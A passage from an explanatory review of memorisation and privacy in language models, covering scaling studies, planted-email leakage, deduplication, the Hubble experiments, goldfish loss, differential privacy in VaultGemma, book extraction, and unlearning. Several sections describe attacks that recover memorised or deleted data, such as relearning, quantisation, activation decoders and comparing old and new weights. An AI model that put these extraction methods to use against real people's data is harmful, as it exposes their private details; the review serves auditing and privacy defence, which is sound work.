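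Larger models memorise more. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith fine-tuned five Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on the same data and found that the memorised share grew roughly as a power of the number of weights. The exponent was 0.43 for code, 0.39 for conversations and 0.83 for web text. A model ten times as large would therefore memorise about 2.7 times as much code, 2.5 times as many conversations and 6.8 times as much web text. Five sizes are few for fitting such a curve, and the exponents for code and conversations have wide uncertainty.

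As models grow, more of the top 1% is actually memorised, so inspectors waste less time. But the total amount of memorised data grows faster than the inspectors' quota, so they find a smaller share of it. A regulator who fixed the inspection effort at 1% would get a weaker guarantee with each larger model.

A small model can still help predict what a larger one will memorise. The 14-billion-parameter model memorised between 93% and 95% of the sequences that the 0.5-billion-parameter model had memorised, and many more. A classifier trained on the small model's results predicted the large model's memorisation with an AUC of 0.965 for web text and 0.909 for code, but only 0.734 for conversations. Classifiers also transferred well between model families and between most kinds of data, so an auditor could reuse one instead of building one for each company.

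These findings don't cover the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, such as instruction tuning or training on people's preferences. The researchers studied only plain next-token training and left out pretraining because of its cost.

### Data that passes one check and leaks later

All these methods assume that whatever a model hasn't memorised by the end of a stage is safe, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that this is false for email addresses. They took real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, and inserted each one once into Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned several models on the result, mainly GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. At every tenth of the run, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages and searched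 its answers for the addresses.

At one checkpoint, the model did not reproduce some addresses it had already been trained on, but it reproduced them at a later checkpoint without being trained on them again. The researchers call this assisted memorisation. It accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments, and late in training it was more common than immediate memorisation.

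Whether an address leaked later depended partly on what the model read in the meantime. For four such addresses, the researchers repeated the stretch of training before the leak seven times, using different data each time. The address came out in only about 36% of the repeats. They suspected that similar names in the later data were responsible. If a model has read john.mccarthy@gmail.com once, further text about people called John or McCarthy might strengthen its memory of each part until it can produce the whole address. To test this, they took 177 addresses that had leaked late, deleted the text with overlapping names from the stretch just before each leak, and trained again. All but 10 of the addresses stopped leaking.

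A model can also forget an address and later reveal it again after training on related text. If a developer tests several checkpoints and releases the one that reveals the fewest addresses, the low count may only be due to chance.

Adding people to a dataset put those already in it at greater risk of having their addresses leaked. The researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, with each larger set including everyone from the smaller ones. When the models sampled among likely tokens, as chatbots usually do, the one trained on half the addresses revealed 57 and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Part of that increase came from the new people, but addresses that had been there from the start also leaked more often, in one case about 7.5 times as often. This happened in 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger dataset.

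Removing addresses from the dataset also exposed new ones. The researchers deleted every address the model revealed, then fine-tuned again from the original model. The new model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that the first fine-tuned model had not. They repeated the cycle until the fourth new model revealed no more addresses in response to the same prompts. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. As a control, they retrained five times without deleting anything, and those models revealed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

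The newly exposed addresses had been close to leaking from the start, since the first model already assigned them higher probability than the addresses that never leaked. Removing the most easily memorised addresses exposed the next most easily memorised ones. Researchers had already seen this effect in image classifiers, and call it the privacy onion.

This seems to conflict with the results on removing risky sequences, but both can be true. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith report the overall share of memorised sequences, which can fall by half even as a few people who were safe before become exposed. Their classifier also uses surprise, which marked the next layer of addresses. Removing everything above a certain risk might therefore work better than removing only what has already leaked. Finding out would require a removal test on emails.

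The address experiments also have limits. The researchers planted the addresses in unrelated text, used fairly small models, studied only one kind of personal data, and followed only fine-tuning. Other work suggests that later training can also bring out text memorised in earlier stages. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o reproduced long passages of a book word for word, while the standard version only followed the plot.

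In these two cases, the model had probably already memorised the text, and its training as an assistant had kept it from reciting it. But with the email addresses, further training seems to have completed the memorisation. An inspector who sees only outputs with no memorised data can't tell which situation applies.

### What an early pass is worth to a regulator

If a pretraining checkpoint reproduces a sensitive record, the finished model will very likely reproduce it too, at least in the models studied, so the law could require the developer to remove the record and test again. If the checkpoint reproduces none, the developer should not be exempt from later tests. The developer could truthfully certify only that those weights, given certain prompts, did not reproduce certain records already used in training.

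A regulator can ask for more when a company fine-tunes a model. The company can rank its records by risk before it starts, review the riskiest, watch for partial copying during the run, and test every record at the end. These checks provide strong evidence about those records in that version of the model, but weaker evidence about pretraining text, which the company may never have seen. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues recommend that audits cover all the data in a model's training history, which would require the original developer to keep its records and either share them or run the tests itself.

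Any such certificate should lapse when someone trains the model further. A company that hosts its model can repeat the test before each update, but this isn't possible for a company that publishes the weights, because it doesn't know what other people will fine-tune them on. When a company deletes one person's data on request and retrains the model, it should test for the people whose data remains as well as for the person who asked.

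Outsiders can do little of this alone, because ranking records by risk requires both the model's weights and the fine-tuning data. A regulator with only chat access could confirm a reported leak, but it could not certify that a model is free of leaks.

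## Can memorisation be prevented by changing the data or the training?

A test partway through training can miss much of what the finished model will memorise, so developers have good reason to make memorisation less likely. They can filter sensitive text out of the dataset, remove repeated copies, keep the model from learning some of the tokens in each passage, or put a mathematical limit on how much any one passage can change the weights. The last two methods also protect text that nobody recognised as sensitive, but the mathematical limit currently makes the model much less capable.

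### Filtering out personal data

A model can't memorise a phone number that was never in its training data. Developers therefore run software that searches the dataset for personal data and either deletes the document or masks the detail. Simple filters look for patterns, such as an @ sign between two strings of letters. Newer ones use a language model that takes the surrounding words into account. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal data in text. Its weights are open, so a hospital could run it without sending patients' records to another company.

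Filtering takes little compute compared with pretraining, and it permanently removes details from the documents it edits. But pretraining datasets are so large that even a good filter misses a lot. If a dataset contains 10 million phone numbers and the filter catches 99% of them, 100,000 remain. The developer also has to decide what counts as personal. A senator's name in a news story is harmless, unlike a patient's name in a leaked file. A filter strict enough to remove every name would badly damage the text of most history books. Removing some people's details can also expose other people's, as the email experiments showed.

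### Deduplication

Web data contains a lot of repeated text, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. Removing nine of the 10 copies would then make the model generate that sequence about 99.9% less often. Methods for detecting memorised sequences also did little better than chance on text that appeared only once.

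Deduplication is the easiest of these methods to recommend, because it also saves computing and many developers already do it. But it still leaves one copy of everything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that this isn't enough for bank passwords and medical records, and that these should never be in training data. In the Enron experiments, some email addresses leaked even though researchers had inserted them only once.

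### The Hubble experiment

In an ordinary dataset, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a passage because the passage was repeated or because it was simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, solved this by randomly choosing whether to insert each test item into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests. They trained eight main models, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. For each combination of sizes, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with the insertions. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset and did not reduce the models' general ability.

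The table shows how well an outsider could use a model's loss to tell inserted items from similar ones the researchers left out. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the passages come from little-read books.

| Copies inserted | Biographies, 1 billion weights | Biographies, 8 billion weights | Book passages, 1 billion weights | Book passages, 8 billion weights |
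|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A single copy was barely detectable on this test, and detection took fewer copies in the larger model than in the smaller one. Recognising that a text was in the training data is easier than getting the model to reproduce it, so these figures don't measure leaks directly. But the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller dataset also leaked details. With 16 copies of a biography, someone who already knew most of it could get the missing detail nearly every time, though someone who knew only the name did much worse.

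One of the two precautions Wei and colleagues recommend is dilution, which means training on more text overall. When they inserted the same texts into a dataset five times as large, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test. They conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset.

Dilution does not fully prevent memorisation, though. Even among 500 billion tokens, 64 copies of a biography were enough for the larger model to recognise it perfectly. If a biography takes about 100 tokens, those copies make up roughly one token in 80 million. For the most repeated biographies, the same model picked the right email address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time. Training on five times as much text also takes about five times the computing, although developers have other reasons to do so. The larger dataset raised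 the 8-billion-weight model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge exam from 28% to 54%, where guessing gives 25%.

The other precaution is to put sensitive data early in training. The researchers trained six more models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. In tests every 2,000 steps on the most repeated items, memorisation rose while the items were being inserted, peaked after the last insertion, and then faded.

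This seems to conflict with the Pythia results, in which the finished model still reproduced about 92% of what an early checkpoint had memorised. The results probably differ because much of the text Pythia memorised kept recurring throughout its dataset, while the text Hubble inserted early did not appear again. In that case, putting a file of patient records first would help only if the same records didn't turn up again later. Hubble tested the effect of order only on its smallest models. Later fine-tuning can also sometimes bring back text that a model seemed to have forgotten.

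Two more Hubble results show what filters and deduplication can miss. In one, the researchers had a language model reword each copy of the biographies. Someone who knew all but one detail about a person could still use the trained model to identify the missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for exact copies. Someone who knew only the name did better with the reworded biographies than with exact copies, at least with the larger model and many copies. Deduplication therefore does little to protect a person whose details appear in a court record, a news story and a forum post, because the three texts are worded differently.

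The researchers also inserted chat logs under invented usernames, leaving out the descriptions of the people speaking. Given a description, the best model picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. A filter that looked only for phone numbers and addresses would have removed nothing from those chats.

### Skipping tokens with the goldfish loss

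Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict every token of a passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposes ignoring the model's predictions for about one token in every *k* during training. The model still reads the whole passage, but it doesn't learn to predict the skipped tokens from that passage. If it later tries to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

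The skipped tokens must be the same each time the passage appears. If they were chosen at random, the model would miss different tokens each time and learn them all after a few copies. The developer therefore chooses which tokens to skip with a fixed rule based on the preceding tokens, for example the last 13, so that identical passages have the same tokens skipped.

Skipping some tokens during training reduces a model's chance of reciting a long passage much more than a short one. Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and each skipped token a probability of 0.95, because it can usually predict the word from context. If training skips one token in three, the chance of reciting 16 tokens falls from 98.4% to 75.3%, while the chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% to 1%.

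The method therefore suits pages of novels better than phone numbers. One gap inside a phone number would protect it well, because a model can hardly guess a missing digit, but a short number may contain no gap. If training skips 2% of tokens, a number five tokens long has a 90% chance of containing no gap (0.98 to the fifth power). If training skips a third, the chance is 13%. If the number appears in several different sentences, the gaps fall in different places, so the model can learn the whole number from those sentences together.

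Experimental results are good for long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on passages they had seen up to 128 times. Each model received 50 tokens and was scored on how closely its next 500 matched the original, with 1 meaning an exact match. The ordinary 8-billion-weight model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Skipping 2% of the tokens did not make the models worse at other tasks.

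*Democratizing AI* (2025) tried the method on much larger existing models, with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, by training them further on Wikipedia and skipping half the tokens. Exact recitation fell to about the level for articles left out of that further training. It rose slightly in the largest model, probably because that model had already memorised the skipped tokens during pretraining. So the method works best if a developer uses it from the start.

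### Differential privacy

The goldfish loss makes recitation less likely but guarantees nothing about any particular record. Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Imagine two training runs on the same data, except that one record is blank in the second. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. Let *S* be any set of possible models, such as all those that would print a certain phone number when asked. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets *D* and *D*′ (in either order) and every set *S*,

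Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Epsilon (*ε*) limits how many times more or less likely one record can make any result. Delta (*δ*) is an extra probability allowed on top of that limit, and developers try to keep it tiny. If both are 0, the record makes no difference. An *ε* of 2 allows a multiplier of about 7.4. If a model trained without someone's record had a one-in-a-million chance of printing her phone number, adding the record could raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus *δ*.

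To achieve this, developers change each training step:

1. They draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one. The gradient is the direction and strength of the change to the weights that would help the model predict that record.
2. They clip the gradients. If one is longer than a set limit *C*, they shrink it to length *C*, so an unusual record that would have pulled 20 times as hard pulls no harder than the limit.
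3. They add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to *C*, and divide by the expected number of records in a batch.
4. They update the weights with this noisy average.

Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides what remains. The developer uses an accounting program to calculate the total *ε* over all the steps. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so a larger batch reduces its relative effect, which is why private training needs very large batches and a lot of computing. Google Research's *VaultGemma*, which announces a model trained this way, adds that the noise also makes training less stable.

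### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee is an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team trained it for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, which comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset. That total is nearly nine times the size of the pretraining mix for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 times as many weights.

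Google ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and found no memorisation in the model trained with differential privacy, even when it counted near-matches that differed by up to 10%. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised some text, although the newer ones had memorised less than the older ones.

The privacy protection made the model much less capable. The table compares its percentage scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

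| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. The low trivia score is unsurprising, because the training limits memorisation of private details, and a fact that appears in only a few documents looks much like one.

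The guarantee is also limited because it covers each sequence rather than each person. Google's data mix could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For text that appears in seven sequences, *ε* is effectively 14, which allows a multiplier of about 1.2 million. Someone whose address is on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection.

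Later tests by other researchers were less reassuring than Google's. They tested about 15,000 sequences and found that the model had memorised 7.6% of them exactly, about 30% less than comparable models. They also tried 200 simple prompts meant to elicit personal information, and 1% produced details they could verify elsewhere. These results are consistent with the guarantee, because a model can still learn text that recurs in many sequences.

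VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only its pretraining data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses the model to study whether private pretraining affects what happens when someone later fine-tunes it on sensitive data. Conversely, private fine-tuning does not protect text that a model memorised during pretraining. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

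VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model pretrained this way. One of its developers, Sinha (2026), still used it as the main example in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, which concentrated on fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights. Private fine-tuning is therefore practical at sizes that private pretraining has not yet publicly reached.

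### Books in released models

Most released models have had much weaker protection than VaultGemma, and some have memorised entire books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied without permission. At every tenth character of each book, the researchers calculated the probability that a sampled answer would pass the 50-token test.

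The table shows how much of each book lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books for training.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
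| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book so well that it produced a nearly perfect copy when prompted with just the first few words. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most models had memorised little of most of the books, however, and only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages could be extracted from Llama 3.1. A developer could truthfully report that low average for a model that had memorised a complete novel, so a rule would also have to set limits for individual works.

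Dilution evidently didn't prevent Llama models from memorising *Harry Potter*. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly ten times as much text as Llama 1, yet the newer model memorised far more of the book. The Hubble experiment kept the number of copies fixed as the dataset grew, but a larger collection of web text probably contains more copies of a famous book and more quotations from it. Fame itself may matter less than this repetition. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and little-read books equally often, the smaller models memorised both about equally, and the larger ones memorised the popular books only slightly more.

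Leaving books out of the training data worked much better. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole books still in copyright. The researchers tested the model on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* with prompts of up to 800 tokens, and could extract only widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which probably came from other sources. A developer can therefore keep a particular book out of a model quite reliably by filtering, as long as the text isn't widely copied online.

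### What a regulator could require and check

Filtering and deduplication are the easiest methods to check, if the developer keeps the final dataset and the software that produced it. An inspector could take a random sample, have people read it for personal details that the filter missed, and count the remaining copies. If they found three phone numbers in 10,000 documents, a dataset of a billion documents would contain about 300,000. The law could cap that rate and require developers to remove copies above a certain length. It would also have to define a near-copy, since a search for exact matches can miss copies with a few changed words.

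Training logs can show when a model trained on each source. It seems too early to prescribe an order for the sources, because the Hubble evidence comes from small models, but requiring developers to keep the logs would let regulators act on better evidence later. With the goldfish loss, an inspector who has the data and the rule for skipping tokens can work out exactly which ones training should have skipped. The inspector would also need the training code and logs to check that the developer used the rule.

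A rule requiring differential privacy would have to define the unit of data it protects, as well as set *ε* and *δ*. For a hospital, that unit should be everything about one patient, since an *ε* of 2 per 1,024-token sequence offers little assurance to someone whose records fill many sequences. An inspector can recalculate *ε* from the batch size, the noise and the number of steps, but confirming that the software clipped every gradient and added the noise correctly is harder. *JAX-Privacy* says that existing training libraries make these steps difficult to implement and audit. Requiring differential privacy when a company fine-tunes a model on medical records is much more reasonable than requiring it for all pretraining, which would be hard to justify while it leaves models years behind those trained without it.

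Regulators could also borrow Hubble's design. A developer would add invented biographies to its dataset in known numbers of copies and hold back similar ones for comparison. Inspectors would then test the finished model on both sets. This would measure the combined effect of any precautions the developer had taken, and it would cost almost nothing. The developer could cheat by filtering out the invented biographies or skipping them during training, so inspectors would still need to check the dataset and the logs.

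## Can personal data be removed from a trained model?

Precautions during training miss some personal data, and many people will object to a model's use of their data only once the model exists. Suppose a patient finds that a chatbot recites her phone number. The company could remove her file from the dataset and train a new model, adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the number, or leave the model unchanged and add software that blocks the number before it reaches the user. People call all three "removal" or "unlearning", but only retraining gives the company a model that never learned from her file.

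Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing information from a model's weights, for example by retraining without it, from suppressing it in what users see, for example with an output filter. Methods that edit the weights are harder to classify. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort these methods by whether their inventors meant to erase knowledge or only hide it, and point to growing evidence that methods meant to erase it often just hide it.

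### Retraining, whole or in part

Researchers judge every other method against retraining, because it directly produces the model that unlearning tries to imitate. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success by the weights. If the patient's number had ended in 9 instead of 8, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. A retrained model meets this definition as long as the number isn't in another document that the developer missed.

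Retraining a model to remove personal data is slow and expensive. For the larger Olmo 3 model, repeating pretraining would take about 47 days and $2.3 million, and the developer would then have to repeat the fine-tuning. A developer could collect removal requests and retrain once for all of them, but doing this four times a year with a model like Olmo would keep its cluster busy for 188 days. Some people would wait three months for the next run to start and almost seven weeks more for it to finish.

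A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the dataset into, say, ten shards, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. If the patient's record is in only one shard, deleting it means retraining one model on a tenth of the data. A developer who saved checkpoints can restart from the last one before training reached the record, which on average saves about half of that retraining.

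Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. Ten requests for records scattered at random would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average, and 30 would affect nearly all of them. Someone whose details are on hundreds of web pages is probably in every shard from the start. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model, and the company has to run all ten to answer a question. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can't convert an existing model to this design, because it has to be used in the original training. Sharding may be more practical for fine-tuning, where a hospital's dataset is small and retraining takes little computation anyway.

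### Editing the weights

Weight editing takes only a short run of further training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual goal and raises the loss on the text to forget. A model trained only to fail on some text soon gets worse at everything else, so developers add a second term for text it should still handle well, called the retain set. Training then lowers

*L* = (average of log *p* over the text to forget) + *λ* × (average loss on the retain set)

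Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the text, and *λ* sets the weight of the retain set. Some versions replace the second term with a penalty for differing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

Gradient ascent is hard to control because log *p* has no lower limit. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with

−(2/*β*) × average of log *σ*(−*β* log(*p*/*p*₀))

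where *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the text, *σ*(*t*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), and *β* sets how quickly the method eases off. Once *p* is far below *p*₀, lowering it further gains almost nothing.

An invented example shows how both methods trade forgetting against general ability. A model gives a probability of 90% to the patient's number and to other facts that it should keep. Each probability *p* comes from a score *s*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and training changes the scores. Suppose the number and the other facts share so many weights that lowering the number's score by 1 also lowers the score of each other fact by 0.25. The last two columns show how hard each method pushes the number's score down at that point, with *β* set to 1.

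| Probability of the number | Probability of the other facts | Push from gradient ascent | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 62% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 48% | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The retain term pushes in the opposite direction. With *λ* at 2.9, its push in the second row is also 0.18, so NPO stops there, at 10% for the number and 75% for the other facts. With *λ* at 1, it stops at about 4% and 70%. Gradient ascent continues at either setting until the model has lost the other facts too, and a *λ* large enough to stop it at 10% would have prevented it from starting. Real models have billions of weights, so training can find less damaging changes, but developers still have to choose how much ability to give up.

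A different method, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern. It is designed to leave the activity on other text unchanged.

### Damage to other people's data

In practice, removing text from a trained model is most likely to damage what the model knows about similar text. In a hospital's model, for example, removing one patient's record could damage what the model learned from other patients' records. Wei and colleagues tested removal on their largest Hubble model, using biographies and book passages that they had inserted 256 times in its training data. They tried to make the model forget half of these and keep the other half. None of the three methods they tried, including RMU, made the model treat the forgotten half like text it had never read while handling everything else as before. All three also damaged the half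 that the model should have kept, even when the retain set (the text used to preserve the model's other knowledge) contained similar text instead of Wikipedia articles.

A model can also infer a removed fact from others it retains. For example, after losing the fact that Ana is Ben's mother, it can still infer this from the facts that Ben and Carl are brothers and that Ana is Carl's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on 55 family relationships. Fully removing one relationship could require removing more than ten others. No method removed at least 80% of the relationships it needed to while keeping at least 80% accuracy on the rest.

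Some of the damage affects people with no obvious connection to the request. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that models can represent different people, brands or medical concepts in overlapping ways, so deleting one also damages what the model knows about another. The model may still answer fluently but wrongly, and a company that checks only the names in the request will miss these errors. Li and colleagues repaired most of the damage afterwards, but a company would first have to work out what else the deletion might affect.

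### What comes back

A model that no longer answers a question may still contain the answer. Deeb and Roger designed a test for this in 2024. They took facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a Llama model with 8 billion weights unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, any improvement on the remaining fifth had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

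After retraining, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining on facts learned in pretraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU and training on wrong answers). The figure slightly overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple choice. If the original scored 60% and guessing gives 25%, then 88% of the original score is about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem, since much of the forgotten knowledge about dates still came back even after RMU had cut accuracy to 25% on material the model should have kept.

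Removal worked better on invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, but RMU did not. This suggests that a hospital has a better chance of removing records it added itself in fine-tuning than data the model learned in pretraining. Tests on fine-tuned facts, which are common in this field, can therefore make a method look better than it is.

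Deletions can also fail when nobody is trying to reverse them. People who run a model on their own computers often store each weight at lower precision to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models edited by methods that also protect general ability retained an average of 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal at full precision, but 83% at four bits per weight. The likely reason is rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.29 and both round to 0.3, the change is lost.

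Harmless fine-tuning can also bring back unlearned information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that knew facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it in two ways and asked for the ten authors' full names. Training on other facts about the same ten people brought back few names, and in one case none. Training on questions asking for other authors' full names brought back many more, sometimes after only a few updates, and with one unlearning method it brought back all ten.

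So the form of the sentences mattered more than their subject. The model had probably learned to avoid answering a certain kind of question, and training on that kind of question reversed this. Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment on *Harry Potter* trivia and found that meaningless filler text restored the answers about as well as text about *Harry Potter* did. A business that downloads an edited model and trains it on its own customer records could therefore restore a stranger's name without knowing that the model had ever contained it.

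Deleted facts can also still be read from a model's internal activity even if the model never outputs them. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read answers from the activity in each layer of edited models. They trained the decoders on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others. When asked the year of a celebrity's party, three edited models answered incorrectly with 2004, 2001 and 2000. An inspector with only chat access would have passed all three models, but a decoder attached near the end of each one read the correct year, 2005.

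### Sturdier methods

Methods published in 2026 do much better on some of these tests. Before making a model unlearn a text, Yoon and colleagues reworded the text in many ways so that the model couldn't simply learn to avoid one kind of sentence. Far fewer names came back after fine-tuning, and the model forgot faster and lost less general ability.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why relearning is so easy. A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and most of the variation between texts is along a few directions. The paper reports that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the numbers along those directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. In its simplified analysis, the share reversed after *T* steps is about 1 − e^(−*cσ*²*T*), where *σ*² is the variation along a direction and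 *c* is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change along one direction, they reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variation. The paper's technique therefore makes its changes along the minor directions instead of the main ones.

They ran Deeb and Roger's test on it, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the results of adding their technique to an existing unlearning method, with and without CIR, an earlier technique that removes the main directions from each training update.

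| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not tested | 65.1% |
| Existing method | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| With the new technique | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The new technique achieves little by itself. When it is combined with CIR, the model does not do much better than guessing on the removed information, even after relearning, and it loses almost no general knowledge. This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024.

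Reisizadeh and colleagues built their decoders into a training method, PARS, which trains decoders to find the deleted facts inside the model while training the model to prevent this. On the invented authors, PARS reduced leakage by 82.7% in a test that draws many answers to each question. The researchers also compared it on news articles with a rival method designed to resist relearning. After relearning, the PARS model reproduced 61% less of the deleted wording than the rival did, but only 19% less of the deleted knowledge.

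None of this yet shows that a developer can remove a real person's details from a pretrained model. Xiao and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge and historical dates, and the standard tests use invented authors and news articles that models learn in fine-tuning. Earlier claims of robustness also give reason for caution. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of training settings on a model designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and recovered the knowledge. A more robust method may hold only until someone tries a different attack, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying indefinitely.

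### When someone still has the old model

Retraining avoids these problems, but it can still expose the deleted data if someone has kept the earlier version. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two models on several datasets, deleted a tenth of each dataset, and repeated the fine-tuning from the original pretrained model. They then gave each model's versions from before and after the deletion the first half of each deleted text, and tried to recover the second half using differences in the versions' next-word predictions. The table shows the share of deleted texts whose second half they recovered exactly.

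| Deleted data | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and books | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News and books | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Hazardous knowledge | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Hazardous knowledge | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

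The retrained models alone revealed almost nothing, so the deletion worked in those models. Much of the leak came from the old model, which anyone with a copy could already have queried. But releasing the new model increased the leak, and for Phi-1.5 it at least doubled the amount recovered in two of the three datasets. Asking for deletion could therefore leave a patient more exposed if the company has already published the old weights.

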